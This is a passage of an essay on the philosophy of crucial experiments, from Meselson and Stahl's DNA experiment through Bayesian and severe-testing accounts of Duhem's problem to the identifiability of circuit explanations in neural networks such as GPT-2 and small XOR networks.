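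On this view, an experiment can support a hypothesis before researchers have secured every auxiliary assumption. Semi-conservative replication and the assumption about single molecules jointly explained the bands, so the bands supported them together. Weber thinks that the error-statistical account of evidence, which requires researchers to rule out possible errors, would never let them reach a conclusion. After Rolfe's test, for instance, a sceptic could still suppose that the molecules were attached in a way that sound waves could not break. But the original experiment had already given a reason to prefer semi-conservative replication, and Rolfe's result made the conservative hypothesis much harder to defend by removing the most obvious way to reconcile it with the bands.

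### Could all three hypotheses have been false?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation may only pick "the best of a bad lot". One reply is that the list of hypotheses was complete. Sherrilyn Roush has argued that either all, some or none of an original DNA strand appears in a daughter molecule, which leaves no fourth possibility. Weber disagrees, because a cell might, for example, destroy the original molecule and make two new ones, or copy DNA by way of another molecule such as RNA.

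His own reply is that the three hypotheses were the only serious candidates given what biologists already knew. Any mechanism had to preserve the DNA's sequence and fit its known chemistry. The pairing between strands offered an obvious way to do this, with existing DNA as a template. The main open questions were whether the template was one strand or two, and how much of it survived. Explanatory considerations had therefore shaped the list of hypotheses before the experiment was run.

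This is a good reason to take the list seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, because background knowledge can be wrong, as Doty's result shows. Weber accepts that risk, since he is defending a fallible inference. His reply is also only as strong as a field's background knowledge, and a new field may have little.

### Baetu's two objections

In *On the Possibility of Crucial Experiments in Biology*, Baetu (2017) denies that this was a crucial experiment, because its results were fragile and the hypotheses it tested were not mutually exclusive.

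Meselson and Stahl's experiment was fragile in at least one way. Pipetting had torn the DNA into pieces without their realising it, and Stahl later said that intact DNA would not have given such clean peaks. According to *Experiment in Biology*, the experiment would not have worked at all with intact DNA, because the bacterium's chromosome is circular and this affects its density. If they had known about the tearing, they could also have ruled out the end-to-end explanation.

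So the experiment succeeded partly by luck. That is a reason to distrust a failed version of it more than a successful one, because tearing DNA into pieces doesn't change its density and could not by itself have created a false band halfway between heavy and light. An unnoticed condition weakens the evidence more when it could have produced the predicted result by itself.

If bacteria could copy DNA in more than one way, evidence for one hypothesis would not automatically be evidence against another. Philip Hanawalt recalls in *Unbalanced Growth, the DNA Replication Cycle and Discovery of Repair Replication* (2023) that he and a student studied bacteria damaged by ultraviolet light, where they found that semi-conservative synthesis was inhibited and discovered a new, non-conservative kind.

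This undermines an argument by elimination, but Weber doesn't use one. The bands also show how common each mechanism was. If conservative replication had produced a tenth of the DNA after one generation, about 5 per cent of the total would still have been fully heavy. Meselson and Stahl saw only the intermediate band, so they could conclude that semi-conservative replication predominated in their cultures. This didn't show that bacteria never replicate their DNA in another way, and they explicitly limited their conclusions to the conditions of the experiment.

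Baetu believes that the experiment mattered because it produced data about the biochemistry of replication, whether or not it tested the three hypotheses. The published conclusions fit this view well. Meselson and Stahl reported that the nitrogen is divided equally between two lasting subunits, and that each daughter molecule receives one. This finding would have been valuable even if nobody had proposed the three hypotheses. But it can also be evidence for one of them, so Baetu's account of the experiment's importance is compatible with much of Weber's.

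### Crucial and decisive experiments

The 2026 article *Crucial Experiments* defends crucial experiments and argues that philosophers have doubted them because they assumed that such an experiment must also be decisive, refuting every possible rival of a hypothesis. The article's own definition requires refuting only the rivals under test. Cassini (2015), in *Una reivindicación de los experimentos cruciales*, makes the same distinction more cautiously, holding that a successful crucial experiment confirms one theory and disconfirms its rivals but need not give sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them.

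Cassini's version is easier to defend. Refuting even one listed rival requires auxiliary assumptions, so a definition that demands refutation faces Duhem's first problem again. Disconfirmation allows for the possibility that one of those assumptions was false.

The 2026 article also analyses crucial experiments in hypothetico-deductive terms: researchers derive predictions from a hypothesis and check them. Weber thinks this misses why the bands were evidence. Semi-conservative replication did not logically imply the bands, but facts about bacteria and centrifuges connected the two. He adds that the bands would have supported the hypothesis just as well if someone had invented it after seeing them. The two accounts therefore differ over whether a hypothesis must have predicted a result or need only explain it.

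Cassini also argues that scientists can describe the result of a crucial experiment in terms that are neutral between the competing theories. Delbrück, Stent and Watson could all have agreed that there was one band, halfway between heavy and light. Circuit researchers can likewise report that the logit difference fell from 3.5 to 0.4 without assuming any account of what the ablated heads were doing.

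### Why networks look ideal for crucial experiments

Researchers can control a neural network far more precisely than a culture of bacteria. *Experiment in Biology* explains what such control could achieve, starting from John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, which compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one. If something happens in only one of them, the factor that differs is at least part of the cause. To test a possible antibiotic, for example, biologists add the compound in a salt solution to some samples of bacteria and the salt solution alone to others.

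This inference becomes deductive if we also assume that the two situations differ in no other causally relevant way and that the system is deterministic. Biologists can only approximate these conditions, by stirring their cultures well and dividing them just before the test. Circuit researchers can come very close, because the trained network does not change between runs and they can give it the same prompt twice, replacing one activation the second time. Rounding on parallel hardware can alter the last digits, but repeating the unmodified run shows by how much. Any larger difference in the output must come from the replacement. On the narrow question of whether the replacement changed the output, researchers can therefore nearly achieve the deduction Duhem demanded.

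Researchers can also read every weight and activation in a network, so nothing in the computation is hidden from them. *Experiment in Biology* describes a 1974 experiment by Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius that shows why this matters. Biochemists disagreed about how cells use the energy from respiration to make ATP, the molecule that powers many of their processes. Peter Mitchell held that respiration builds up a difference in proton concentration across a membrane, and that this difference drives ATP production. Most of his opponents expected an unknown chemical intermediate. Racker and Stoeckenius put the ATP-making enzyme into artificial membranes with a bacterial protein that pumps protons when illuminated. When they switched on the light, ATP formed. They had assembled the system from purified parts, none of which could have supplied the intermediate, so opponents could not easily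 attribute the result to a hidden ingredient.

Finally, researchers can measure many of the things that a defender of a circuit explanation might blame for a failed prediction. They can print the logits for the whole vocabulary to see whether another word outranks both names after an ablation. They can also compare each head's output with and without the ablation to see whether later heads compensated. Many checks on a network take minutes, whereas Meselson and Stahl waited about five years for the test that excluded end-to-end pairs.

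### What exact control leaves open

The method of difference establishes that replacing one activation with another changed the output by a certain amount. A circuit explanation is also a claim about what the original activation contributed. The two activations usually differ in several ways, and the size of the effect does not show which difference mattered.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) distinguishes information that a state merely carries from information that the system uses. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing factory, but only the information about the streets helps someone find their way. Researchers with complete access to a network can measure what information an activation carries, but to learn whether the network uses it, they will probably have to change the activation and see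 whether the behaviour changes in a way that fits the supposed content.

This requires a well-chosen comparison, like the salt solution in the antibiotic test. Under the two rival accounts, the S-inhibition heads pass on either the name to avoid or its position. If a researcher runs the sentence about Mary and John and patches these heads with activations from the version ending "Mary gave a drink to", the name to avoid changes from "John" to "Mary" and its position changes from second to first. Both accounts predict a shift towards "John", so the result cannot favour either, however exact the patch.

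A better source is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the name to avoid is still "John" but now comes first. If the heads transmit the name, the patched network should still answer "Mary". If they transmit the position, the name movers should avoid the first name in the original sentence and answer "John". This comparison could be crucial in the weak sense, but it would also run into Baetu's second problem, because Wang and colleagues found that both signals have an effect.

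Weber's standard for a good explanation is also harder to apply to networks. If ablating the name movers barely changes the logit difference, the simplest explanation is that they contribute little. Saying that they normally copy the name requires another mechanism to make up for their loss, much as the conservative hypothesis required end-to-end pairs. But GPT-2 small does contain backup name movers, so the more complicated explanation may be the true one. Biologists in 1957 had no reason to expect the pairs, whereas circuit researchers know that compensation happens. Which explanation is best depends on such background knowledge, which a single result does not supply.

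Background knowledge also narrows the list of candidates less. The design of a transformer rules out many circuits, since an attention head cannot read from a later layer in the same run or attend to a later token. But the permitted connections can implement many algorithms, and researchers have nothing as restrictive as the chemistry of DNA for judging which are plausible.

Weber's argument also assumes that experimenters understand the experimental mechanism well, partly because they designed some of it. Meselson could use DNA from a virus to study his centrifuge separately from the bacteria. In a patching experiment, the change reaches the output through the network's later layers, which are part of what researchers are trying to explain. Researchers can record every number in those layers and still not know whether a later head responded to the information they meant to change or to something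 else in the inserted activation.

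## The case for degrees: how far one result should move belief

A researcher who is unsure whether an ablation worked as intended can still learn something from it. Bayesian reasoners express beliefs as probabilities between 0 and 1 and revise them as evidence comes in. They assign probabilities to both the circuit explanation and the assumptions behind the experiment, and one result can change both. When a prediction fails, Duhem's question of what to blame becomes a question of how far to lower each probability.

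For two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, Bayes' theorem takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H2 before the experiment, and the *posterior odds* are the same ratio afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H2 is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten.

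### One ablation, with invented numbers

Suppose H1 is the hypothesis that head group X carries a behaviour, and H2 is the hypothesis that group Y does. Researchers ablate X and check whether performance drops. The method counts as *sound* if auxiliary assumptions such as A1 to A6 all hold, and *unsound* if any fails. The probabilities in this example are invented.

If the method is sound, a drop has a probability of 0.95 under H1 and 0.05 under H2. If it is unsound, a drop has a probability of 0.6 under either hypothesis, because a badly chosen replacement value may disrupt the network whichever group does the work. Researchers who think there is an 80 per cent chance that the method is sound should average the two cases:

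probability of a drop under H1 = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88

probability of a drop under H2 = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16

A drop therefore favours H1 by 0.88 / 0.16, or 5.5 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on how far they trust the method:

| Probability that the method is sound | Drop under H1 | Drop under H2 | Likelihood ratio | H1 after a drop, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.325 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
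| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.947 | 0.056 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 |

A drop can favour H1 by at most 19 to 1, because that is the ratio (0.95 / 0.05) when the method is known to be sound. Whether that is enough to believe H1 depends on how probable H1 was before the experiment. A researcher who started with a 1 per cent probability for H1, and a 0.8 probability that the method is sound, should raise the probability of H1 to only about 5 per cent after seeing a drop.

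### Sharing the blame

Now suppose that the researchers were confident of H1, at 0.9, and that performance does not drop. Either H1 is wrong, or the method is unsound, or they were unlucky. There are four possible situations, and Bayes' theorem weights each by how probable it was beforehand and how well it predicted the result:

| Situation | Prior probability | Probability of no drop | Product | Posterior probability |
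|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 true, method sound | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| H1 true, method unsound | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.072 | 0.38 |
| H2 true, method sound | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| H2 true, method unsound | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

Adding up the rows lowers the probability of H1 from 0.9 to about 0.56, and the probability that the method is sound from 0.8 to about 0.58.

The same result changes confidence in H1 and in the method by different amounts if researchers start with different beliefs. Researchers who gave H1 and H2 equal chances would lower H1 to 0.125 and become slightly more confident in the method, at 0.83. Researchers who started with 0.99 confidence in H1 would still give it 0.93, but would lower their confidence in the method to 0.37.

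The philosopher Jon Dorling gave the best-known Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem, using the moon's motion as his example. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained why the moon was gradually speeding up. John Couch Adams later found an oversight in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter.

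In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) reconstructs astronomers' beliefs with a probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption about tides. If the assumption was true, Newton's theory ruled out the observation, and astronomers gave only about 2 per cent of their probability for rival theories to ones that could explain it. If the assumption was false, the observation was equally likely whether Newton's theory or a rival was true. On these figures, the observation lowers the probability of Newton's theory only from 0.9 to 0.897, but lowers that of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

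Dorling shows that the assumption's lower prior probability was only a minor reason that it fell further. When he exchanges the two priors, Newton's theory falls from 0.6 to 0.56 and the assumption from 0.9 to 0.07. Newton's theory fell so little because nearly all its serious rivals had the same difficulty explaining the moon's motion, so abandoning the theory would not have helped.

A crucial experiment is different, because the rival does predict the result. Dorling finds that in the simplest case of this kind, whichever of the hypothesis and the assumption was more probable beforehand loses less probability. In the ablation example, the simplest case would be one where a drop was certain if H1 was true and the method sound, and impossible otherwise. Observing no drop would then lower the probability of H1 from 0.9 to 0.64 and that of soundness from 0.8 to 0.29. In the example as given,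 soundness falls only to 0.58, because an unsound ablation causes a drop more often than not, which makes unsoundness a poor explanation for seeing none. The size of each fall therefore depends on how well each explanation predicts the result, as well as on the prior probabilities.

### Two forms of Duhem's problem

Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, objects that the standard solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. It uses more than the bare fact that the hypothesis and the assumption cannot both be true. Strevens instead works out the effect of that fact alone, and finds that the division of blame then depends almost entirely on the prior probabilities. For H1 at 0.9 and soundness at 0.8, the two had a joint probability of 0.72. Learning only that they are not both true gives

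new probability of H1 = (0.9 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.64

which is the simplest case again. The practical advice is to test a hypothesis with the most probable assumptions available. Otherwise a failed prediction will mostly discredit the assumptions and leave the hypothesis nearly untouched.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied with a lottery example. One claim is that the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 5 or 11, and the other is that it is numbered 4 to 9. Each covers six tickets, so they are equally probable. We then learn that the winner is numbered 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. The claims can no longer both be true, but three of the seven remaining tickets fit the first and four fit the second. Their probabilities now differ because we learned more than that one of them was false.

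Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, use this dispute to separate two forms of Duhem's problem. In the *logical form*, we know only that the prediction failed, and Duhem was right that we cannot tell from this whether to blame the hypothesis or the assumptions. In the *epistemic form*, we also know something about how well supported each of them is, or how well its failure would explain the result. This form can have a solution, and they argue that scientists solve it every day. They classify Weber's inference to the best explanation as a solution of this kind, along with the Bayesian ones.

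In purely logical terms, researchers would know only that an ablation failed to produce the predicted drop. They hardly ever know so little. They usually also know which value they inserted, how other heads responded, and whether the same procedure has misled people before. They can disagree about how much weight to give this information, but they do not have to treat every assumption as equally suspect.

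### Why a second method adds more than a second run

If two ablations both produce a drop, the strength of the combined evidence depends on whether they could share an error. Suppose they use different methods, each with a 0.8 chance of being sound, and one method's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so two drops favour H1 by 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30 to 1.

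Now suppose they repeat the method on a new sample of prompts. If the method is sound, the two results are independent evidence. But if an unsound method produced the first drop, the same error will produce the second. The probability of two drops is 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.842 under H1 and 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.122 under H2. The combined ratio is about 6.9 to 1, only slightly higher than the 5.5 to 1 from a single drop.

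Further repetition would not help. A third drop would lower the ratio to about 6.7, because a sound method occasionally misses a true effect, while the recurring error produces a drop every time. A long unbroken run of drops therefore starts to suggest the error. Repeating the ablation on the *same* prompts would add nothing, since the results would be identical.

Independent results are hard to get. Mean ablation and resample ablation insert different values, so one may avoid an error that the other makes. But under either method, later heads might compensate for the ablated head, and two results that share this weakness together count for less than 30 to 1.

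Repetition has an advantage in some circumstances, as Bovens and Hartmann (2002) show in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They model an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability each time. Two positive reports from one instrument can then support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two instruments. This happens when

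(1 − r) × (1 − a) > 1/2

where r is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. With both at 0.2, and a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, two reports from the same instrument raise a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.80, and two from different instruments raise it to 0.77. A random device that seldom gives positive reports would be unlikely to give two, so agreement is evidence that the instrument works.

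The result depends on errors varying at random from one use to the next. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that independent sources regain their advantage if an unreliable source is systematically biased, as the unsound ablation above is. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both models because their unreliable instruments provide no relevant information. Real ablation methods probably fall between reliable and uninformative, since a poor replacement value may distort the measured effect in the same direction every time and still leave some trace of what the head was doing.

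Two methods can also disagree. Dorling discusses two experiments that tested for correlations that quantum theory predicts and theories of "local hidden variables" rule out. Richard Holt did not find the correlations, and John Clauser did. Dorling supposes that both men slightly favoured hidden variables, that they gave Holt's apparatus a 0.8 probability of being reliable and Clauser's 0.5, and that Clauser's preliminary result had a 1 per cent chance of being a fluke. The probability of quantum theory falls from 0.45 to 0.14 after Holt's experiment, then rises to 0.89 after Clauser's.

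The result from the less trusted apparatus prevails because the two could have erred in different ways. Noise or poor sensitivity can easily hide a correlation but is unlikely to create one. The same reasoning applies to ablation. Suppose an unsound method could only hide a drop, as it would if later heads compensated, and so showed a drop just 5 per cent of the time under either hypothesis. With the probability of soundness still at 0.8, a drop would favour H1 by 0.77 / 0.05, or about 15 to 1, instead of 5.5 to 1. Researchers therefore need to know which way a method tends to err as well as how often.

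### Mayo's objection: test the excuse

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks this whole approach answers the wrong question. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), she calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" in which we are given the conclusion scientists reached and have to find degrees of belief that would justify it. If we swap the theory and the assumption throughout the calculation, the blame falls on the theory instead. Showing that someone with certain beliefs should blame the assumption does not show that the assumption is false. In the ablation example, the same result leaves one researcher's belief in H1 at 0.125 and another's at 0.93, and neither has found out whether the ablation worked.

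Mayo thinks probability should describe how reliable a test is, not how strongly anyone believes a hypothesis. A hypothesis passes a *severe test* if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the hypothesis were false. In the ablation example, if H2 is true, a sound ablation of X has a 95 per cent chance of producing no drop, and an unsound one has a 40 per cent chance. So if a drop occurs, H1 has passed a severe test against H2 if the ablation is sound, but a poor one if it is unsound. On this approach, researchers should investigate whether the ablation is sound rather than average the two cases according to how confident they feel.

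An excuse for a failed prediction has to pass a severe test of its own. Mayo imagines a researcher who expects a substance to cause lung cancer but finds no extra cases among people exposed to it. The researcher then searches the data and suggests that the exposed people took more vitamins, which offset the harm. The suggestion fits the evidence, but such a search would probably have turned up some offsetting factor even if the substance were harmless.

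Self-repair is a close parallel. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each had a 5 per cent chance of contributing noticeably more after an ablation for some unrelated reason, we would expect to find about seven such heads by searching through all of them, so finding a few would not show that they had compensated for the ablation. Naming the heads in advance and then ablating them together with the original ones would be a better test.

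Mayo's historical example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice the deflection that Newton's did, and most of the evidence favoured Einstein. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes for the extra bending, including that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics could reject this explanation without first agreeing about Einstein, by arguing that it required a large fall in temperature that nobody had observed and that the effect would have been far too small in any case.

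One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's prediction. The astronomers discounted it, arguing that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. On Dorling's account, they had no direct evidence of distortion but judged it probable, because heat was more likely to affect that telescope than the other and would have shifted the images towards that prediction. But Mayo quotes notes from the expedition that record "a serious change of focus" when the astronomers developed the plates. This supports her account, because a change of focus is a reason to distrust the plates whichever theory they favour.

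Severity also depends on how strong the claim is. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives an example in which 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true average is above 150 degrees passes with a severity of about 0.98. The severity falls to 0.84 for the claim that it is above 151, and to 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153. Similarly, an ablation that lowers performance may severely test the claim that a head contributes to the task, but only very weakly test the claim that the head copies names.

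Mayo's other complaint is about comparing hypotheses that do not cover all the possibilities. Suppose one claim is that 90 per cent of swans are white and its rival is that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the rival, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first claim is infinite. Yet the first claim has hardly been tested, because the true figure could be 30 per cent. A ratio of 17 to 1 for H1 over H2 has the same limitation. A third hypothesis, that the behaviour needs both X and another group, Z, predicts a drop just as strongly as H1 does, so the experiment cannot separate it from H1.

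### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer part of the complaint about prior belief. Dorling argues that the numbers only need to be roughly right if the conclusion survives reasonable changes to them. Even if astronomers had been 99 per cent sure that tidal friction was negligible, the probability of that assumption would have fallen to 0.165, and that of Newton's theory only to 0.75. Researchers can also report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own prior odds. In the ablation example, the ratio of 5.5 does not depend on the prior probability of H1, but it does depend on the probability that the method is sound. Researchers can show this dependence in a table of ratios for different values of that probability.

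Dorling's account is still weak as history, because nobody knows what odds a nineteenth-century astronomer would have accepted. Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesian reasoning as a way to analyse scientific methods, but doubts that the account would have impressed Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who demanded much of historical reconstructions.

van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, also claim severity for their own side. They argue that a hypothesis which makes specific, risky predictions gives an experiment more expected evidential value. On this view, severity matters when researchers choose an experiment. An intervention for which H1 and H2 predict clearly different outputs is worth more, on average, than one where both predict a drop of some size.

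Mayo replies that this leaves severity out of the assessment once the result is in, and selective reporting shows why that matters. Suppose researchers try ten independent variations of a sound ablation and report only one that produced a drop. Taken at face value, the drop favours H1 by 19 to 1. But under H2, the chance of at least one drop in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Since at least one drop is almost certain under H1, the report favours H1 by only about 2.5 to 1. A Bayesian who knows about the other attempts can include them and get this answer, but one who sees only the published result can't tell from the likelihood ratio that anything is missing.

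The two sides agree more about what to do than about what probability means. Testing an assumption separately, as Mayo recommends, can also give a Bayesian good reason to raise the probability of soundness from 0.8 to 0.99, which triples the weight of a drop. Neither side has a way to score rival explanations that nobody has thought of. Mayo's tests rule out particular errors, and a Bayesian has to guess how much probability to reserve for unknown hypotheses.

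The most useful improvement would be to replace invented numbers with measured ones. Dietrich and Honenberger describe an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a scientist tests two microscopes on cells whose staining is already known. Of 100 stained cells, 6 look unstained through the first microscope and 14 through the second. Of 100 unstained cells, 98 look unstained through the first and 99 through the second. With either microscope, an unstained cell is therefore at least seven times as likely as a stained one to look unstained. Circuit researchers can do something similar by ablating parts of small networks whose workings they already know and counting how often the method gives a wrong result. These error rates would apply to a language model only to the extent that the method fails in the same ways there.

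## The case that there may be no single correct circuit

Bayesian updating and severe testing help only when rival explanations predict different results. In networks small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit, several circuits usually pass the same tests equally well. This problem is called contrastive underdetermination.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, a circuit explanation is *identifiable* if the chosen evidence fits it and no other admissible explanation. If two circuits fit equally well, running the same test on more prompts will never distinguish them.

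### Every explanation of one small network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic gates, then listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. One of the gates was XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks had so few neurons that the researchers could test every candidate explanation.

Circuit researchers often first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the gate perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, where an interpretation is a way of assigning logic gates to the circuit's neurons so that together they compute XOR. That makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

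Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that might carry it out. They then test whether swapping activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts. In the same network, 159 ways of matching an algorithm's variables to neurons passed this test completely and included no unnecessary neurons.

These explanations may not all be serious rivals. A network could compute XOR as "x or y, but not both", or as "x without y, or y without x". These are competing claims about what happens inside the network, because the intermediate steps differ. But suppose a neuron is highly active unless both inputs are 1. We can read high activity as "true" and say the neuron computes NOT-AND, or read it as "false", say the neuron computes AND, and adjust our description of the next gate to match. These two descriptions differ only in how we label the activity, so we don't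 need an experiment to choose between them. The number of interpretations therefore depends on which differences we count. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss as relabelings, because they contain different neurons or connections.

The number of valid explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. It fell when one network had to learn several tasks, plausibly because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks and also learn far more tasks, so the first trend suggests they would have more valid explanations and the second suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and again found more than one circuit that fitted.

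### Identifiable relative to what?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

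Methods for explaining neural networks can go wrong in a similar way. In one of the paper's tests, simple classifiers used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive. They did much better than chance, but not significantly better at any layer than classifiers that used untrained copies of BERT with random weights.

Comparison with random networks can expose a false discovery like this one. It doesn't help when several incompatible explanations all fit a trained network, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards as the deeper problem. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and argues that nobody can say whether an explanation is identifiable without first specifying three things:

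- the *queries*, such as "what does the network output if we set this activation to zero?", and how much weight each one gets;
- the *admissible explanations*, such as all circuits made of attention heads;
- the *error measure*, which scores the gap between the explanation's answer and the network's.

An explanation e then has an average error, or risk:

L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

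Here D is the error measure. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore, such as the relabelled neuron above. Interchange-intervention accuracy fits this scheme because it equals 1 − L when every swap has the same weight and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one.

On this view, identifiability depends on the intervention as well as the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* illustrates the idea with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, two circuits that are indistinguishable under one kind of intervention can be easy to distinguish under another.

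Once researchers have fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure, the network determines which explanation does best, so the result is not a matter of taste. Researchers could still choose queries that favour the circuit they like. The framework doesn't prevent this and only requires them to report which queries they chose.

### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is A OR B, so it always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

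The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To measure faithfulness, we set everything outside the circuit to 0. If we keep only A, the output is A OR 0, which equals X. If we keep only B, the output is also X, and keeping both changes nothing, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

Preferring the smallest faithful circuit does not decide between {A} and {B}, since each has one component. Swapping A and B would leave the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Each circuit also leaves out half of what the network does.

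Interventions on single components can do better. Each circuit predicts what will happen, on the understanding that components outside it make no difference:

| | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| Predicted by {A} | X | 0 | 1 | X | X |
| Predicted by {B} | X | X | X | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted by {A, B} | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |

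Setting A to 0 doesn't change the network's output, because B still carries X. This refutes {A}, which predicts an output of 0 even when X is 1, but leaves {B} and {A, B}. Setting A to 1 makes the output 1 whatever X is. This refutes {B}, which predicts that the output will still follow X, but leaves {A} and {A, B}. Both interventions are needed to leave {A, B} as the only candidate.

Now suppose that nobody had thought of {A, B}, and the only stated rivals were {A} and {B}. Setting A to 0 and setting A to 1 would then each be a crucial experiment in the weak sense, but the first would select {B} and the second would select {A}. The results would conflict even with no noise and no faulty assumption about the method, because the true explanation is missing from the list.

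Setting both components at once doesn't help either. {A} implies that the output always equals A, and {B} implies that it always equals B. The output of an OR gate always equals at least one of its inputs, so no single run can refute both of the wrong circuits.

However, a patching experiment usually consists of many runs. Suppose a researcher patches A with its value from the opposite input, once when X is 0 and once when X is 1. The output changes in the first run and stays the same in the second. {A} predicts a change in both runs, {B} predicts none, and only {A, B} predicts one change out of two. If the two runs count as one experiment, that experiment picks out the right circuit. But reporting only that the output changed half the time would not distinguish this OR network from one that computes A AND B, in which the output would stay the same in the first run and change in the second.

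The example also shows that a component's lack of effect when ablated doesn't prove it is uninvolved, though this inference is common. Ablating either A or B alone has no effect, so the inference would rule out both, yet ablating them together fixes the output at 0. Setting A to 0 shows only that the network doesn't need A while B is intact. This is not self-repair, because B does the same thing whether or not A is working.

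GPT-2 contains a similar pattern. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified three connections that, without the rest of the network, could complete the sentences about Mary and John with 86.7 per cent accuracy. When they removed any one of the three from the full network, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or above. When they removed any two, it fell to about 31 per cent. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have dismissed all three.

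Removing components one at a time can also make it seem that a circuit cannot be reduced further when it can. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit with three components that stops being faithful if any one of them is removed, but remains faithful if the second and third are removed together. This could happen if those two cancelled each other out, so that removing only one left the other's effect unopposed. "Minimal" therefore has several meanings, and a circuit that can't lose any single component may not be the smallest faithful one.

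### Subcircuits 34 and 44

In the two-pathway network, we know in advance which interventions will separate the circuits. "Which Circuit is it?", a series of posts by unruly abstractions, examines a case where we don't. The author trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and the author focused on two of the best, numbered 34 and 44.

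Behaviour alone did not decide between the subcircuits. The author added random noise to the inputs and then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). Neither test clearly favoured one. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the tests did separate the leading candidates, but one subcircuit was more robust to noise and another did better on unfamiliar inputs.

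The author then intervened on individual neurons in the first network and compared the effects with what each subcircuit predicted:

| Neurons changed | Values inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | Within the normal range | 34 matches the network slightly better than 44 |
| Inside the subcircuit | Far outside the normal range | Most subcircuits pass, so the test is uninformative |
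| Outside the subcircuit | Within the normal range | Both pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Far outside the normal range | Both fail |

The more extreme interventions did not distinguish the subcircuits any better. One likely reason is that these neurons use an activation function that flattens out at high and low values. Once an inserted value is extreme enough, the neurons that receive it give almost the same output in every subcircuit.

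The conclusion is less clear when both subcircuits fail. Neurons outside them had a large effect on the output, which suggests that both leave out something relevant. But Duhem's first problem arises again in this network of four hidden neurons. The experiment inserted values that the network never produces on ordinary inputs, so a defender of either subcircuit could reject the test.

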